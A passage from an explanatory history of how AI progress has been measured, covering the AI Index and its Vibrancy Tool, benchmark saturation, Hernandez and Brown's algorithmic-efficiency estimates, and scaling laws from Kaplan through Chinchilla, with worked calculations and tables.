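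These results are compatible with OpenAI's. The largest experiments were using far more computation while any given result was becoming cheaper to reproduce. A government would look at the first trend if it worried about universities being priced out of research, and at the second if it worried about how quickly a capability spreads to people with small budgets. Perrault and colleagues ended the chapter by calling for metrics of AI systems' efficiency as well as their raw capabilities.

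### How the Vibrancy Tool compares countries

The 2017 and 2018 editions included an experimental "AI Vibrancy Index", which combined trends in universities and industry into one measure of how lively the field was. In 2019 the idea became the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which compared 28 countries on 34 indicators grouped under research and development (R&D), the economy, and inclusion. A country qualified if it had data for at least 24 indicators. Perrault and colleagues called single national rankings "notoriously tricky", and instead of publishing one, they let each user choose how to weight the indicators.

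Papers, dollars and robots come in different units, so the tool first converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values among the countries. The country with the most AI papers scores 100 and the one with the fewest scores 0. The tool then adds up the weighted scores:

AI Vibrancy = W1 × R&D + W2 × Economy + W3 × Inclusion

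A user can move the weight on any indicator or press one of three buttons. One gives all the indicators equal weight, another counts only absolute totals, and another counts only figures per head of population. The scores for 2018 show how much this choice matters. Each cell gives the score for the absolute total, followed by the score per head:

| Indicator | United States | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
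| Conference papers | 100 / 33 | 80 / 6 | 5 / 87 |
| Journal papers | 80 / 40 | 100 / 12 | 3 / 100 |
| Deep-learning papers | 100 / 27 | 49 / 3 | 6 / 100 |
| Start-up funding | 100 / 37 | 77 / 7 | 3 / 65 |
| Average of the four | 95 / 34 | 77 / 7 | 4 / 88 |

Among the United States, China and Singapore, the United States has the highest totals and Singapore's are very small, but per person Singapore is far ahead and China is last. Both rankings are valid, since a defence ministry may care about totals and a small country's education ministry about output per person. Letting users set the weights is therefore a reasonable answer to the objection that rankings hide value judgements.

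It does not remove all of those judgements, because the designers still chose the indicators. With equal weights, R&D supplies 21 of the 34 indicators, or 62 percent of the total, while inclusion supplies three. All 21 R&D indicators come from papers, patents, citations and references, and none measures how well a country's AI systems perform. Because each score depends on the highest and lowest values, a country's score can fall while its own output rises if the leader grows faster. In funded start-ups, the United States scored 100, China 21 and France 8, and faster growth in the United States would have lowered the other two scores. Stanford HAI still maintains the tool, which now covers 36 countries.

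### The workshop of October 2019

While preparing the 2019 report, the Index team invited critics and data specialists to a workshop at Stanford on 30 October. More than 150 people from universities, companies, governments and non-profits attended and heard over 40 presentations. Mishra and colleagues published the results in a paper in September 2020. Clark listed both the AI Index and OpenAI as affiliations. The paper sets out six problems: defining AI, measuring technical progress, using data on publications, and measuring AI's economic effects, social effects and risks.

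Definition comes first because the other measurements depend on it. One participant, Susan Woodward of Sandhill Econometrics, asked whether an "AI company" makes AI tools, uses them, or does both. Any count of companies, investment or jobs depends on the answer. Publication data have the same weakness, and inferring authors' gender or country automatically from their names creates another problem. Mishra and colleagues hoped that better bibliographic data might eventually show how an idea passes from a paper into practical use.

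Workshop participants questioned the benchmark scores that the Index had reported from the beginning as a measure of technical progress. When researchers all work on one dataset, they may produce systems that suit its peculiarities and do worse elsewhere, which statisticians call overfitting. Biased data can create the same illusion of progress. And when researchers replace an easy test with a harder one, they end the long time series that a policymaker would want. Mohsen Bayati gave an example from medicine, where many methods with promising published scores had never been widely used because they did not fit the constraints of real healthcare.

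Economic measurement was difficult partly because of cost. Several researchers were using job advertisements to estimate how many firms had adopted AI, since surveys are slower and more expensive. Advertisements show which skills a company wants, but not whether AI has changed how it works. Brynjolfsson added that firms need a long time to reorganise around a new technology, so productivity gains may not appear until years after the investment. Susan Athey, a Stanford economist, described the general problem in the opening talk. Researchers cannot wait ten years to learn whether a training programme raised people's earnings, so they need short-term measures that predict the long-term result. But raising a short-term measure can sometimes make the long-term result worse.

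Workshop participants had more questions about AI's risks and effects on society than methods for measuring them. They had little information on where people were using AI for social purposes, and asked which metrics could track faked videos, surveillance or autonomous weapons. The paper acknowledges these gaps but proposes few replacements for the measures it criticises. It expresses the hope that it will "inspire research agendas".

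### Benchmarks that wear out

GLUE, a set of nine language tasks released in May 2018, shows how fast a test could lose its value. By June 2019, systems had passed the score of non-expert humans. GLUE's creators had already published a harder version, SuperGLUE, in May 2019. Within five months, Google's T5 model scored 88.9 on it, against a human score of 89.8.

Perrault and colleagues reported both results and asked Sam Bowman, whose group at New York University developed the tests, to interpret them. Bowman said researchers were solving hard tasks about as fast as they could think of them, but had not solved language understanding "in any satisfying way". He added that the models had clear weaknesses that nobody yet had a fair way to measure. In the same chapter, Perrault and colleagues pointed out that a benchmark usually exists because somebody can build a system that partly solves it,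 so a collection of benchmarks will tend to show progress and leave out tasks where there is none.

By 2026 the Index had partly addressed that selection problem by including failures alongside successes. Its latest edition reports that an AI system won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that the best model reads analogue clocks correctly only 50.1 percent of the time and robots succeed at 12 percent of household tasks. The co-chairs, Yolanda Gil and Perrault, write that benchmarks are saturating and that independent tests do not always confirm developers' results. Stanford HAI's announcement, *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), describes a widening gap between how fast AI is advancing and how well people can measure it. The Index now reports this problem more openly but has no remedy for it, because it compiles other people's tests and depends on their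 quality.

### Counting what is easy to count

Counts of papers, companies and job advertisements filled much of the early reports, partly because a small team could compile them from existing records every year. These counts measure interest in AI, and rising interest is compatible with almost any view of the technology. For example, an opinion piece in SupplyChainBrain, a logistics trade publication, cited the first edition's 18,664 papers and 743 venture-backed companies while arguing that current AI was brute force and did not deserve to be called intelligent, a claim the counts neither support nor contradict.

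Later editions come closer to measuring effects. The 2026 report estimates that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to American consumers, and reports that employment among US software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20 percent since 2024. It also counts 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. This count begins to answer the workshop's question about measuring harm, but it also rises when more people use AI or when journalists pay more attention to its failures.

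### Members with a stake in the results

The most serious criticism of the Index concerns its independence. Of the eighteen people on the 2026 committee, five have a company among their affiliations: Clark (Anthropic), Manyika (now at Google), Shoham (AI21 Labs), Juan Carlos Niebles (Salesforce) and Lyons (JPMorgan Chase). Stanford HAI describes the Index as independent, and argues that the field needs neutral measurement because so much of the data comes from organisations with a stake in AI's success. Clark and Manyika work for two of the leading organisations of this kind, and the 2026 report ranks both companies' models. Its main findings list Anthropic's best model as the world leader, 2.7 percent ahead of the top Chinese model.

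Industry membership of the committee does not alone prove bias, and some of the findings are awkward for the companies concerned. The 2026 report criticises leading developers for disclosing less about their models and for publishing capability scores far more consistently than safety and fairness results. If industry members controlled the committee, they would have had reason to soften both criticisms.

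Influence over the report's content is harder to detect. In 2019 the Index printed a striking number from OpenAI, one of its sponsors, while an OpenAI employee sat on its committee, and it left out the main published objection to extending the trend. The omission may have been innocent, since Perrault and colleagues had hundreds of figures to summarise and OpenAI's was the best-known estimate available. But according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page, senior policymakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have cited the reports, and they would have had little reason to look for the objection elsewhere. The 2026 edition lists the research group Epoch AI among its data suppliers, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

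## 2020: Measuring improvement in algorithms

The editors of the 2019 AI Index had asked for measures of how efficient AI systems are, as well as how capable. Five months later, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI published one in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that training a network to recognise pictures as well as AlexNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, a halving about every 16 months. Their study complemented OpenAI's 2018 count of the growth in developers' compute use by measuring the fall in compute needed for a given result.

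### Fixing the result and counting the work

Researchers usually report a better algorithm as a higher score, such as 93 percent on ImageNet when the previous best was 92. Hernandez and Brown thought such scores were a poor measure of overall progress, because scores on different tests are hard to compare and a higher score may only reflect more compute.

Computer scientists avoid these problems when they compare sorting programs. Every correct program produces the same sorted list, so they compare the number of steps. For a list of n items, many simple methods need about n² steps, while the quicksort algorithm needs about n log n on average. For a million items, that is roughly a trillion steps compared with 20 million. Hernandez and Brown did the same with neural networks by fixing the accuracy and counting the operations needed to reach it.

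They set the target at 79.1 percent of ImageNet test pictures with the right label among five guesses. This was the score of a public re-implementation of AlexNet, a few points below the one its designers had reported. Hernandez and Brown then took public versions of fourteen later networks, trained each on the same 1.28 million pictures, and noted how many passes through the data it needed to match AlexNet. The designers of a fifteenth, EfficientNet, supplied its figures. The compute is then:

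FLOP = (operations per picture) × 3 × (number of pictures) × (passes through the data)

The 3 covers the whole of a training step, as in OpenAI's 2018 count. For the oldest and newest networks this gives:

AlexNet: 0.77 × 10^9 × 3 × 1.28 × 10^6 × 90 = 2.66 × 10^17 FLOP

EfficientNet: 0.39 × 10^9 × 3 × 1.28 × 10^6 × 4 = 5.99 × 10^15 FLOP

Dividing the first total by the second gives 44. The AlexNet total is a little over half of OpenAI's 2018 figure because Hernandez and Brown evidently counted a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation. That doesn't affect the ratio.

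These are the networks that held the record for efficiency at some point:

| Network | Year | Passes needed | Billion operations per picture | Teraflop/s-days | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 3.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 25 |
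| EfficientNet | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.069 | 44 |

(A teraflop/s-day is a thousandth of a petaflop/s-day.) Networks reduced training compute in different ways. GoogLeNet used more than twice as much compute per picture as AlexNet but needed only 8 passes through the training data, while ShuffleNet needed 24 passes but used very little compute in each. Some newer networks, VGG-11 and a wide version of ResNet, took more compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, although VGG-11 went on to a higher final accuracy.

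Hernandez and Brown credited the gains to several ideas. Designers left out many of the possible connections inside a network, added shortcuts that let information skip layers, and rescaled the numbers passing between layers to keep them in a steady range. Some used a program to search for a good design, and others chose a better network size. Shrinking a ResNet-50 to suit AlexNet's level of performance cut the compute by a factor of 2.1. This explanation is less rigorous than the measurement of the gains, because Hernandez and Brown tested only a few features by removing them. They relied mainly on less direct evidence, including what the designers had credited, and noted that designers have an incentive to stress what is new.

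The total surprised people. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that the AI researchers he spoke to had expected about a tenfold gain. The essay *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* connects the surprise to a common belief that AI had advanced mostly by putting more compute into fairly crude algorithms.

### Why the gains multiply

Hernandez and Brown compared their result with Moore's law, which would have made computation about 11 times cheaper over the same seven years. Their 44-fold gain from better algorithms is a reduction in the number of operations, which faster chips do not change. Better hardware reduces the price of each operation, so the two savings multiply.

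Suppose a laboratory's budget bought one petaflop/s-day in 2012. By 2019 the same money would buy 11, and on this task each of those would accomplish what 44 did in 2012:

1 × 11 × 44 = 484 petaflop/s-days in 2012 terms

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. OpenAI compared it to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012. The 44-fold gain equals about 5.5 halvings of cost and the 11-fold gain about 3.5, so together they halved the cost of reaching AlexNet's level nine times in seven years, or about once every nine months.

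OpenAI thought that tracking efficiency would give policymakers a more accurate sense of what AI capabilities cost and how that cost would change. At the combined rate, a capability that cost $10 million to train would cost about $21,000 seven years later, which matters to anyone relying on price to keep it out of the wrong hands. As algorithms improved, models trained with the amount of computation set by a fixed legal threshold in FLOP would also be more capable each year. Running a trained model took less computation too. Five years after AlexNet, ShuffleNet could label pictures equally well with 18 times fewer operations.

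Hernandez and Brown also combined their result with the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs. For the period to 2018 they used ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain instead of EfficientNet's 44:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

By this estimate, the largest AI experiments of 2018 had 7.5 million times as much effective compute as those of 2012. The 300,000-fold increase in compute used in this estimate already includes the gains from Moore's law. If cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about seven in that increase, the remaining factor of about 43,000 came from using more chips and spending more money.

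Hernandez and Brown called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest. They defined effective compute through an experiment nobody has run, in which someone scales up the models of 2012, with more data and some tuning but "nothing more clever than that", until they match the systems of 2018. The calculation also multiplies figures from two different kinds of system, since the 300,000 depends on AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, and the 25 comes from labelling photographs.

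Even if the estimate is right, most of the growth came from compute. The 300,000-fold increase in compute is 18.2 doublings, and the 25-fold efficiency gain adds 4.6, about a fifth of the total. Hernandez said the two effects were close enough in size that a model of progress needed both. Koehler asked how 25 could be close to 300,000, and Hernandez answered that 25 was a lower bound and the true figure could sometimes be a hundred or a thousand times higher. That would put the combined estimate anywhere from 7.5 million to 7.5 billion. He also argued, more defensibly, that because the gains multiply, doubling efficiency is worth as much as doubling compute.

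### Translation, Go and Dota 2

One task from 2012 is a narrow basis for a claim about algorithms in general, so Hernandez and Brown looked for other cases in which a later system had matched an earlier one:

| Task | Earlier system | Later system | Reduction | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
| Translation | GNMT | Transformer | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
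| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

All four rates are much faster than the one for ImageNet, but they come from single pairs of systems over short periods. For translation, Hernandez and Brown took Seq2Seq's compute as 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP. The smaller version of the transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP in its whole training run and matched Seq2Seq's score about 20 percent of the way through:

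4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) = 61

The Seq2Seq figure is for an ensemble, a set of separately trained copies whose predictions are combined, and it is five times the chip-time estimate in OpenAI's 2018 post. The comparison is fair because Seq2Seq needed the ensemble to reach that score, but a good part of the factor of 61 comes from no longer training several copies. Estimates also depend heavily on which version of a system is chosen. For GNMT, Google's translation system, Hernandez and Brown estimate 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about a fiftieth of OpenAI's 2018 estimate for the production version.

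The Go figure rests on an estimate that AlphaZero used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero in total, and on its having caught up after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 = 8

The Dota figure is the weakest. After OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OpenAI trained Rerun from scratch to the same skill with a fifth of the compute. But OpenAI Five had trained for ten months while the game's makers changed its rules about every two weeks. Some of its compute went into adapting to those changes, and Hernandez and Brown could not separate out that part. OpenAI's blog post also gives the interval as three months instead of two, which would lengthen the halving time by half.

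Hernandez and Brown warned that the Go and Dota rates each came from one research group's work over a short time, so they belonged to "a different regime" from the ImageNet trend. They still thought the two cases supported their view that the figure of 25 was too low for the most advanced systems. If Go improved only threefold more over the next five years, and Dota fivefold, both would match the pace of image recognition.

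Hernandez and Brown found similar long trends outside machine learning. Between the early 1990s and about 2012, programs for a class of planning and scheduling problems became about 500,000 times faster on fixed hardware, doubling in speed every 13 months. Robert Bixby, who did that analysis, headed a company that sold such software, and Hernandez and Brown pointed out that he had an incentive to show large gains. They left open whether AI had its own Moore's law for algorithms, but the podcast Clearer Thinking later introduced Hernandez as having helped to show that there was one.

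### How far the result depends on the set-up

A few choices about training had a large effect on the 44-fold figure. Networks usually learn with large corrections at first and smaller ones later, and the standard recipe cut the size of the corrections tenfold after every 30 passes through the training data. Many networks reached AlexNet's level on pass 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown therefore shrank the corrections smoothly for every network they retrained except AlexNet. Final accuracy hardly changed, but measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold, equivalent to 16 to 32 months of progress at the rate they were measuring.

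The measured gain depends as much on AlexNet's own training as on that of its successors. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final score after 62 passes, then trained for another 28 to reach it. Hernandez and Brown calculated that the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold if its designers had stopped at 62. EfficientNet, at the other end of the series, reached the target in four passes after its designers had shortened the gentle opening phase of its training from five passes to one. One more pass would have reduced the gain to about 35-fold. The halving time is less sensitive than the ratio, since a 30-fold gain over seven years still means a halving about every 17 months.

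Hernandez and Brown thought that, on balance, tuning made their estimate of the gain too low. Designers tune networks for their final accuracy, so only AlexNet had been tuned to reach AlexNet's accuracy. More tuning of the other networks could only have increased the gain. The re-implemented AlexNet also started from better initial settings than the original, which made the baseline harder to beat.

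The choice of AlexNet's level is a more serious problem. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, argued that the measured rate depends heavily on the level chosen. If the target is easy, an old network can reach it with a little more compute, and better algorithms seem to have saved little. If it is very hard, an old network might need an almost unlimited amount, and the algorithms seem to have done nearly everything. Their own model of ImageNet results gave these halving times (accuracy here means that the network's first guess is right):

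| Accuracy required (%) | 60 | 70 | 80 | 84 | 88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time (months) | 7.7 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 0.67 |

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* summarises this as a roughly tenfold difference. Nearly all of it comes from the last column, where the target is close to the best accuracy anyone had achieved without extra training data. Between 60 and 84 percent accuracy, the halving time changes by less than a third. AlexNet scores about 63 percent on this measure, which is within that range, so the choice of target accuracy cannot explain most of the gap between Hernandez and Brown's 16 months and Erdil and Besiroglu's overall estimate of nine. The margin of error on the nine-month estimate is wide enough to include 16.

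Hernandez and Brown had worried about the same thing and repeated the exercise at the accuracy of ResNet-50, which gets 92.9 percent of images right in five guesses. They reported a tenfold reduction over four years and a halving time of 17 months, close to 16. But the public leaderboard that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet, a 23-fold reduction, although the same row gives it as 10. If the compute figures are right, the halving time at this harder level was about 11 months, which makes the check much less reassuring.

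Counting only the final training run also leaves out the compute used to find the design. OpenAI's 2018 count had included all of Google's Neural Architecture Search, but the 2020 measurement of EfficientNet left out the search that found its design. Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that such searches widen the gap between the compute used in the final run and the compute used in development. This problem does not affect the 7.5 million estimate because it uses ShuffleNet v2.

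### Abilities that no earlier system had

Measuring how much less compute a new system needs to match an old one leaves out the old system's own breakthrough. The series starts with AlexNet, so it excludes the advance that made AlexNet famous. Hernandez and Brown thought that algorithms often save the most compute just before an ability first appears. As an example, they imagined scaling up DQN, DeepMind's program for Atari games, until it could play Go as well as AlphaGo. They thought this could easily take 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo had used, or more. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that some older systems improve smoothly with more compute, while others "fall off a cliff" and would make no progress with any amount.

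This is a good reason to think that 44 is too low, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. If an old method could never reach the new ability, the saving in compute is infinite. If it could, someone would have to pay for an enormous training run to measure the saving. Hernandez and Brown suggested using scaling laws to estimate the compute required, by measuring how an old system improves with compute and extending the curve. Erdil and Besiroglu noted that some new designs are worse than old ones at small scale and better only at large scale, so a test at AlexNet's level can miss their advantage entirely.

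### The leaderboard

Hernandez and Brown's most basic problem was a shortage of data points, and OpenAI hoped other researchers would supply more. It opened the leaderboard on the code-sharing site GitHub, with separate records for matching the performance of AlexNet and ResNet-50 in image recognition and of Seq2Seq and GNMT in translation. Anyone could submit a new record with supporting calculations. Image networks could train only on ImageNet, but translation systems could use any data. OpenAI also wanted to recognise progress made with little compute, often at universities, and thought the most efficient designs would be good candidates for scaling up. VentureBeat noted in its report on the launch that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and two American universities had already argued the year before for judging papers on efficiency as well as accuracy.

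The leaderboard seems never to have become active. As of January 2025, GitHub's records showed no changes after 1 June 2020, less than a month after the paper appeared. A copy from June 2025 still has the twelve entries OpenAI compiled from its own analysis, the newest of which is EfficientNet from May 2019, and the folder for outside calculations contains only a placeholder. OpenAI gave no public explanation. Hernandez, whose address was listed as the contact, later moved to Anthropic, but there is no evidence that his departure caused the inactivity.

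Researchers had little reason to take part, so the leaderboard stayed empty. Hernandez said in the interview that nobody, including him, had yet tried to minimise the compute needed to reach AlexNet's level. He thought this made the figure more trustworthy, since people distort a measure once they compete on it. OpenAI later ran a more popular contest, described in its *What Parameter Golf taught us*. Entrants had ten minutes on eight chips to train a language model that, with its code, fitted into 16 megabytes, and the lowest loss won. More than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 entries in eight weeks, encouraged by $1 million of sponsored computing and by knowing that OpenAI was looking for people to hire. But that contest fixed the compute and let performance vary, so it did not extend the 2020 series.

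## 2020–2023: Scaling laws as a tool for forecasting and planning

Hernandez and Brown suggested using scaling laws to estimate how much compute an old method would need to match a new one. Their OpenAI colleagues had published such laws for language models four months earlier, in January 2020. Developers soon used these laws to estimate how well a model would do before paying to train it. They could train a few small, far cheaper models and extend the line through their losses.

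### Baidu's learning curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu had published an earlier study of scaling, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained versions of leading systems for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on portions of the data that started at around a thousandth of the full set and roughly doubled in size each time. For each portion, they searched for the model that performed best. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time in total.

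In all four fields the error followed a power law:

error = α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant that depends on the problem, and β is a negative number that sets how steeply the error falls. Under a power law, doubling the data cuts the error by the same percentage whether the data grows from a thousand examples to two thousand or from a million to two million. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the results form a straight line, which is easy to extend.

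Most theoretical work had predicted that error would scale with dataset size with an exponent of −0.5 or −1, but Hestness and colleagues found exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. For translation the exponent was about −0.128, so halving the error takes about 225 times as much data (2^(1/0.128)). At −0.5 it would take four times as much. Better network designs lowered the error but did not make it fall faster as data increased.

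Hestness and colleagues wanted developers to use these curves to estimate how much data and computing a target accuracy would require, and to decide whether a larger dataset was worth collecting. They expected the curves to flatten at both ends, because a model trained on very little data does no better than guessing, and some errors remain however much data it has.

### Three power laws for language

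Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, varied model size and compute as well as data. They trained transformers on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a word in this dataset averaged about 1.4 tokens. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The parameter counts exclude the *embeddings*, a table that converts each token into numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them.

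Three power laws described the results, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute in petaflop/s-days:

| Limiting factor | Loss | Doubling it cuts the loss by | Ten times as much cuts it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Data | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 3% | 11% |

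Each law holds only when the other factors are not holding the model back, and the compute law assumes a model of the best size for the budget. For compute, the calculation is:

10^(−0.050) = 0.89

Increasing compute tenfold therefore reduces the loss by about 11 percent, for example from about 2.66 at one petaflop/s-day to about 2.37 at ten. The loss is the negative logarithm of the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, so that probability rises from about 7 percent to 9 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.050) = 2^20).

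The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, and the model's shape hardly affected it. A network with six very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, so a forecaster could ignore most details of a transformer's design. When Kaplan and colleagues tested the models on books and Wikipedia, the loss fell in parallel with the loss on web text. But they had no solid theory for any of these trends, and they warned that without one it was difficult to know when to trust the laws.

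Amodei guided the project, and Brown helped write the training software. Kaplan and colleagues thanked Clark and Hernandez, among others, for discussions and comments.

### Planning a large run from small ones

Kaplan and colleagues also gave a simple way to estimate training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is in FLOP. A model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, and the 6 is the product of the same factors of 2 and 3 that OpenAI had used in its 2018 count. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

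6 × 175 × 10^9 × 300 × 10^9 = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 3,650 petaflop/s-days, roughly twice Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero. The approximation leaves out some operations whose number depends on how much text the model considers at once, but these were a small share of the total in most large models of the time. DeepMind later compared the approximation with a full count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than 10 percent. An outsider can therefore estimate a language model's training compute from its parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on, if the developer publishes both.

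A developer usually knows the compute budget (C) in advance, because it depends on how many chips are available and for how long. With C fixed, doubling the size of the model (N) halves the amount of text it can train on (D). To find the best balance, the developer trains small models of many sizes on small budgets and notes which size reaches the lowest loss at each budget. Extending a line through those best sizes to the full budget gives N, and dividing C by 6N gives D. The small runs also show what loss to expect from the large run, so the developer can tell whether it is going wrong.

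Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

With a thousand times the compute, a developer should make the model about 155 times as large but train it on only 6.5 times as much text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict the table above, where data has a larger exponent than parameters. The two are consistent because a larger model learns more from each token, so it needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

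Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size would need only 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. They noted that a smaller model could be worth the extra training compute because it takes less compute to run afterwards. They also advised developers to stop training early, when the loss was still about 10 percent above what the model would eventually reach. Reaching a given loss this way would take 65 percent less compute than training a model to within 2 percent of its final loss, although the model would have to be 2.7 times as large.

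### GPT-3 and other kinds of data

For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. The largest, GPT-3, was ten times the size of any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token. They cited Kaplan's finding that loss improves smoothly with scale as a reason to expect gains. They were most interested in the models' ability to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. No scaling law covered this ability, but they thought it plausible that few-shot learning would improve along with the loss.

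The losses of the GPT-3 models followed a power law in compute, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses to illustrate how transformers scale. The fitted exponent was 0.048, compared with Kaplan's 0.050. For a run of GPT-3's size, Kaplan's formula gives a loss of about 1.76 and the new fit about 1.73. The close match is only suggestive because the two groups of models were trained on different text. Still, Kaplan's formula came close at a much larger scale, since GPT-3 used some 260 times the roughly 14 petaflop/s-days that his usual recipe would have used for his largest model.

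GPT-3's test scores also rose with model size on most tasks. On a set of trivia questions, it scored 64.3 percent without examples and 71.2 percent with them. It still struggled with some reading comprehension tests and with judging whether one sentence followed from another. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that several participants in a workshop on GPT-3 expected performance to keep improving in much larger models.

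Kaplan and colleagues had predicted that their laws would eventually fail, because two of them conflicted. If developers followed the recommended split, the amount of text would grow so slowly that the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. The two lines crossed at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, although these estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of ten. They described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but within months GPT-3 had used more than a third of that compute.

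In October 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, extended the method to images, video, pictures with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. Heewoo Jun, who had worked on the Baidu study, was one of the authors. They added a constant to the formula:

L = L∞ + (C0 / C)^α

L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can perfectly predict the next pixel or word. The rest is the *reducible loss*, and the power law applies to this part. These are some of the fits:

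| Data | L∞ | α | Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 35% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 21% |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 28% |
| Mathematics | 0.14 | 0.17 | 32% |
| Text (GPT-3) | not measurable | 0.048 | 10% |

The figure for text is not directly comparable with the others. Loss showed no sign of levelling off even in the largest language models, so Henighan and colleagues could not estimate L∞ and had to fit the power law to the whole loss.

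In one experiment, researchers further trained image-generating models to classify photographs. Classification kept improving with model size even where the loss on generating images had almost stopped falling, so larger models can be more useful even when their loss is barely lower. In mathematics, larger models did better overall, but size gave no additional help on problems harder than those in training.

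The best model size grew with compute, C, roughly as C^0.7 for every kind of data tested, close to the rule for text. This seemed to strongly confirm Kaplan's split between parameters and data, but all the evidence came from one group using the same approach, so the results could all have contained the same mistake.

### Chinchilla and the split between parameters and data

Over the next two years, developers built larger models but trained them on about the same amount of text. GPT-3, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher all trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG trained on 270 billion. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded that all of these models were too large for their compute budgets.

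The DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways. One was to train each size of model for four different lengths of time and pick out the lowest loss achieved at every level of compute. Another was to fix nine compute budgets and vary the model size within each, which produced a U-shaped curve whose lowest point marked the best size. They also fitted a single formula to the final losses from both sets of runs. All three gave a much more even split than Kaplan's:

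| Estimate | Parameters grow as | Data grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each level of compute | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

With a thousand times the compute, a developer should now make both the model and the dataset about 32 times larger.

The fitted formula shows where the loss comes from:

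L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the part that no model can remove. The second term is the cost of having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the cost of limited training. To find the best split, substitute C/(6N) for D and find the N at which the loss stops falling. At that point:

0.34 × 406.4 / N^0.34 = 0.28 × 410.7 / D^0.28

It follows that N grows as C^(0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28)), or about C^0.45. (Hoffmann and colleagues give 0.46, presumably from unrounded exponents.)

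To test their conclusion, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The middle rows of this table apply their formula to both models:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
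| 6ND (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Loss due to limited parameters | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss due to limited training | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Score on MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
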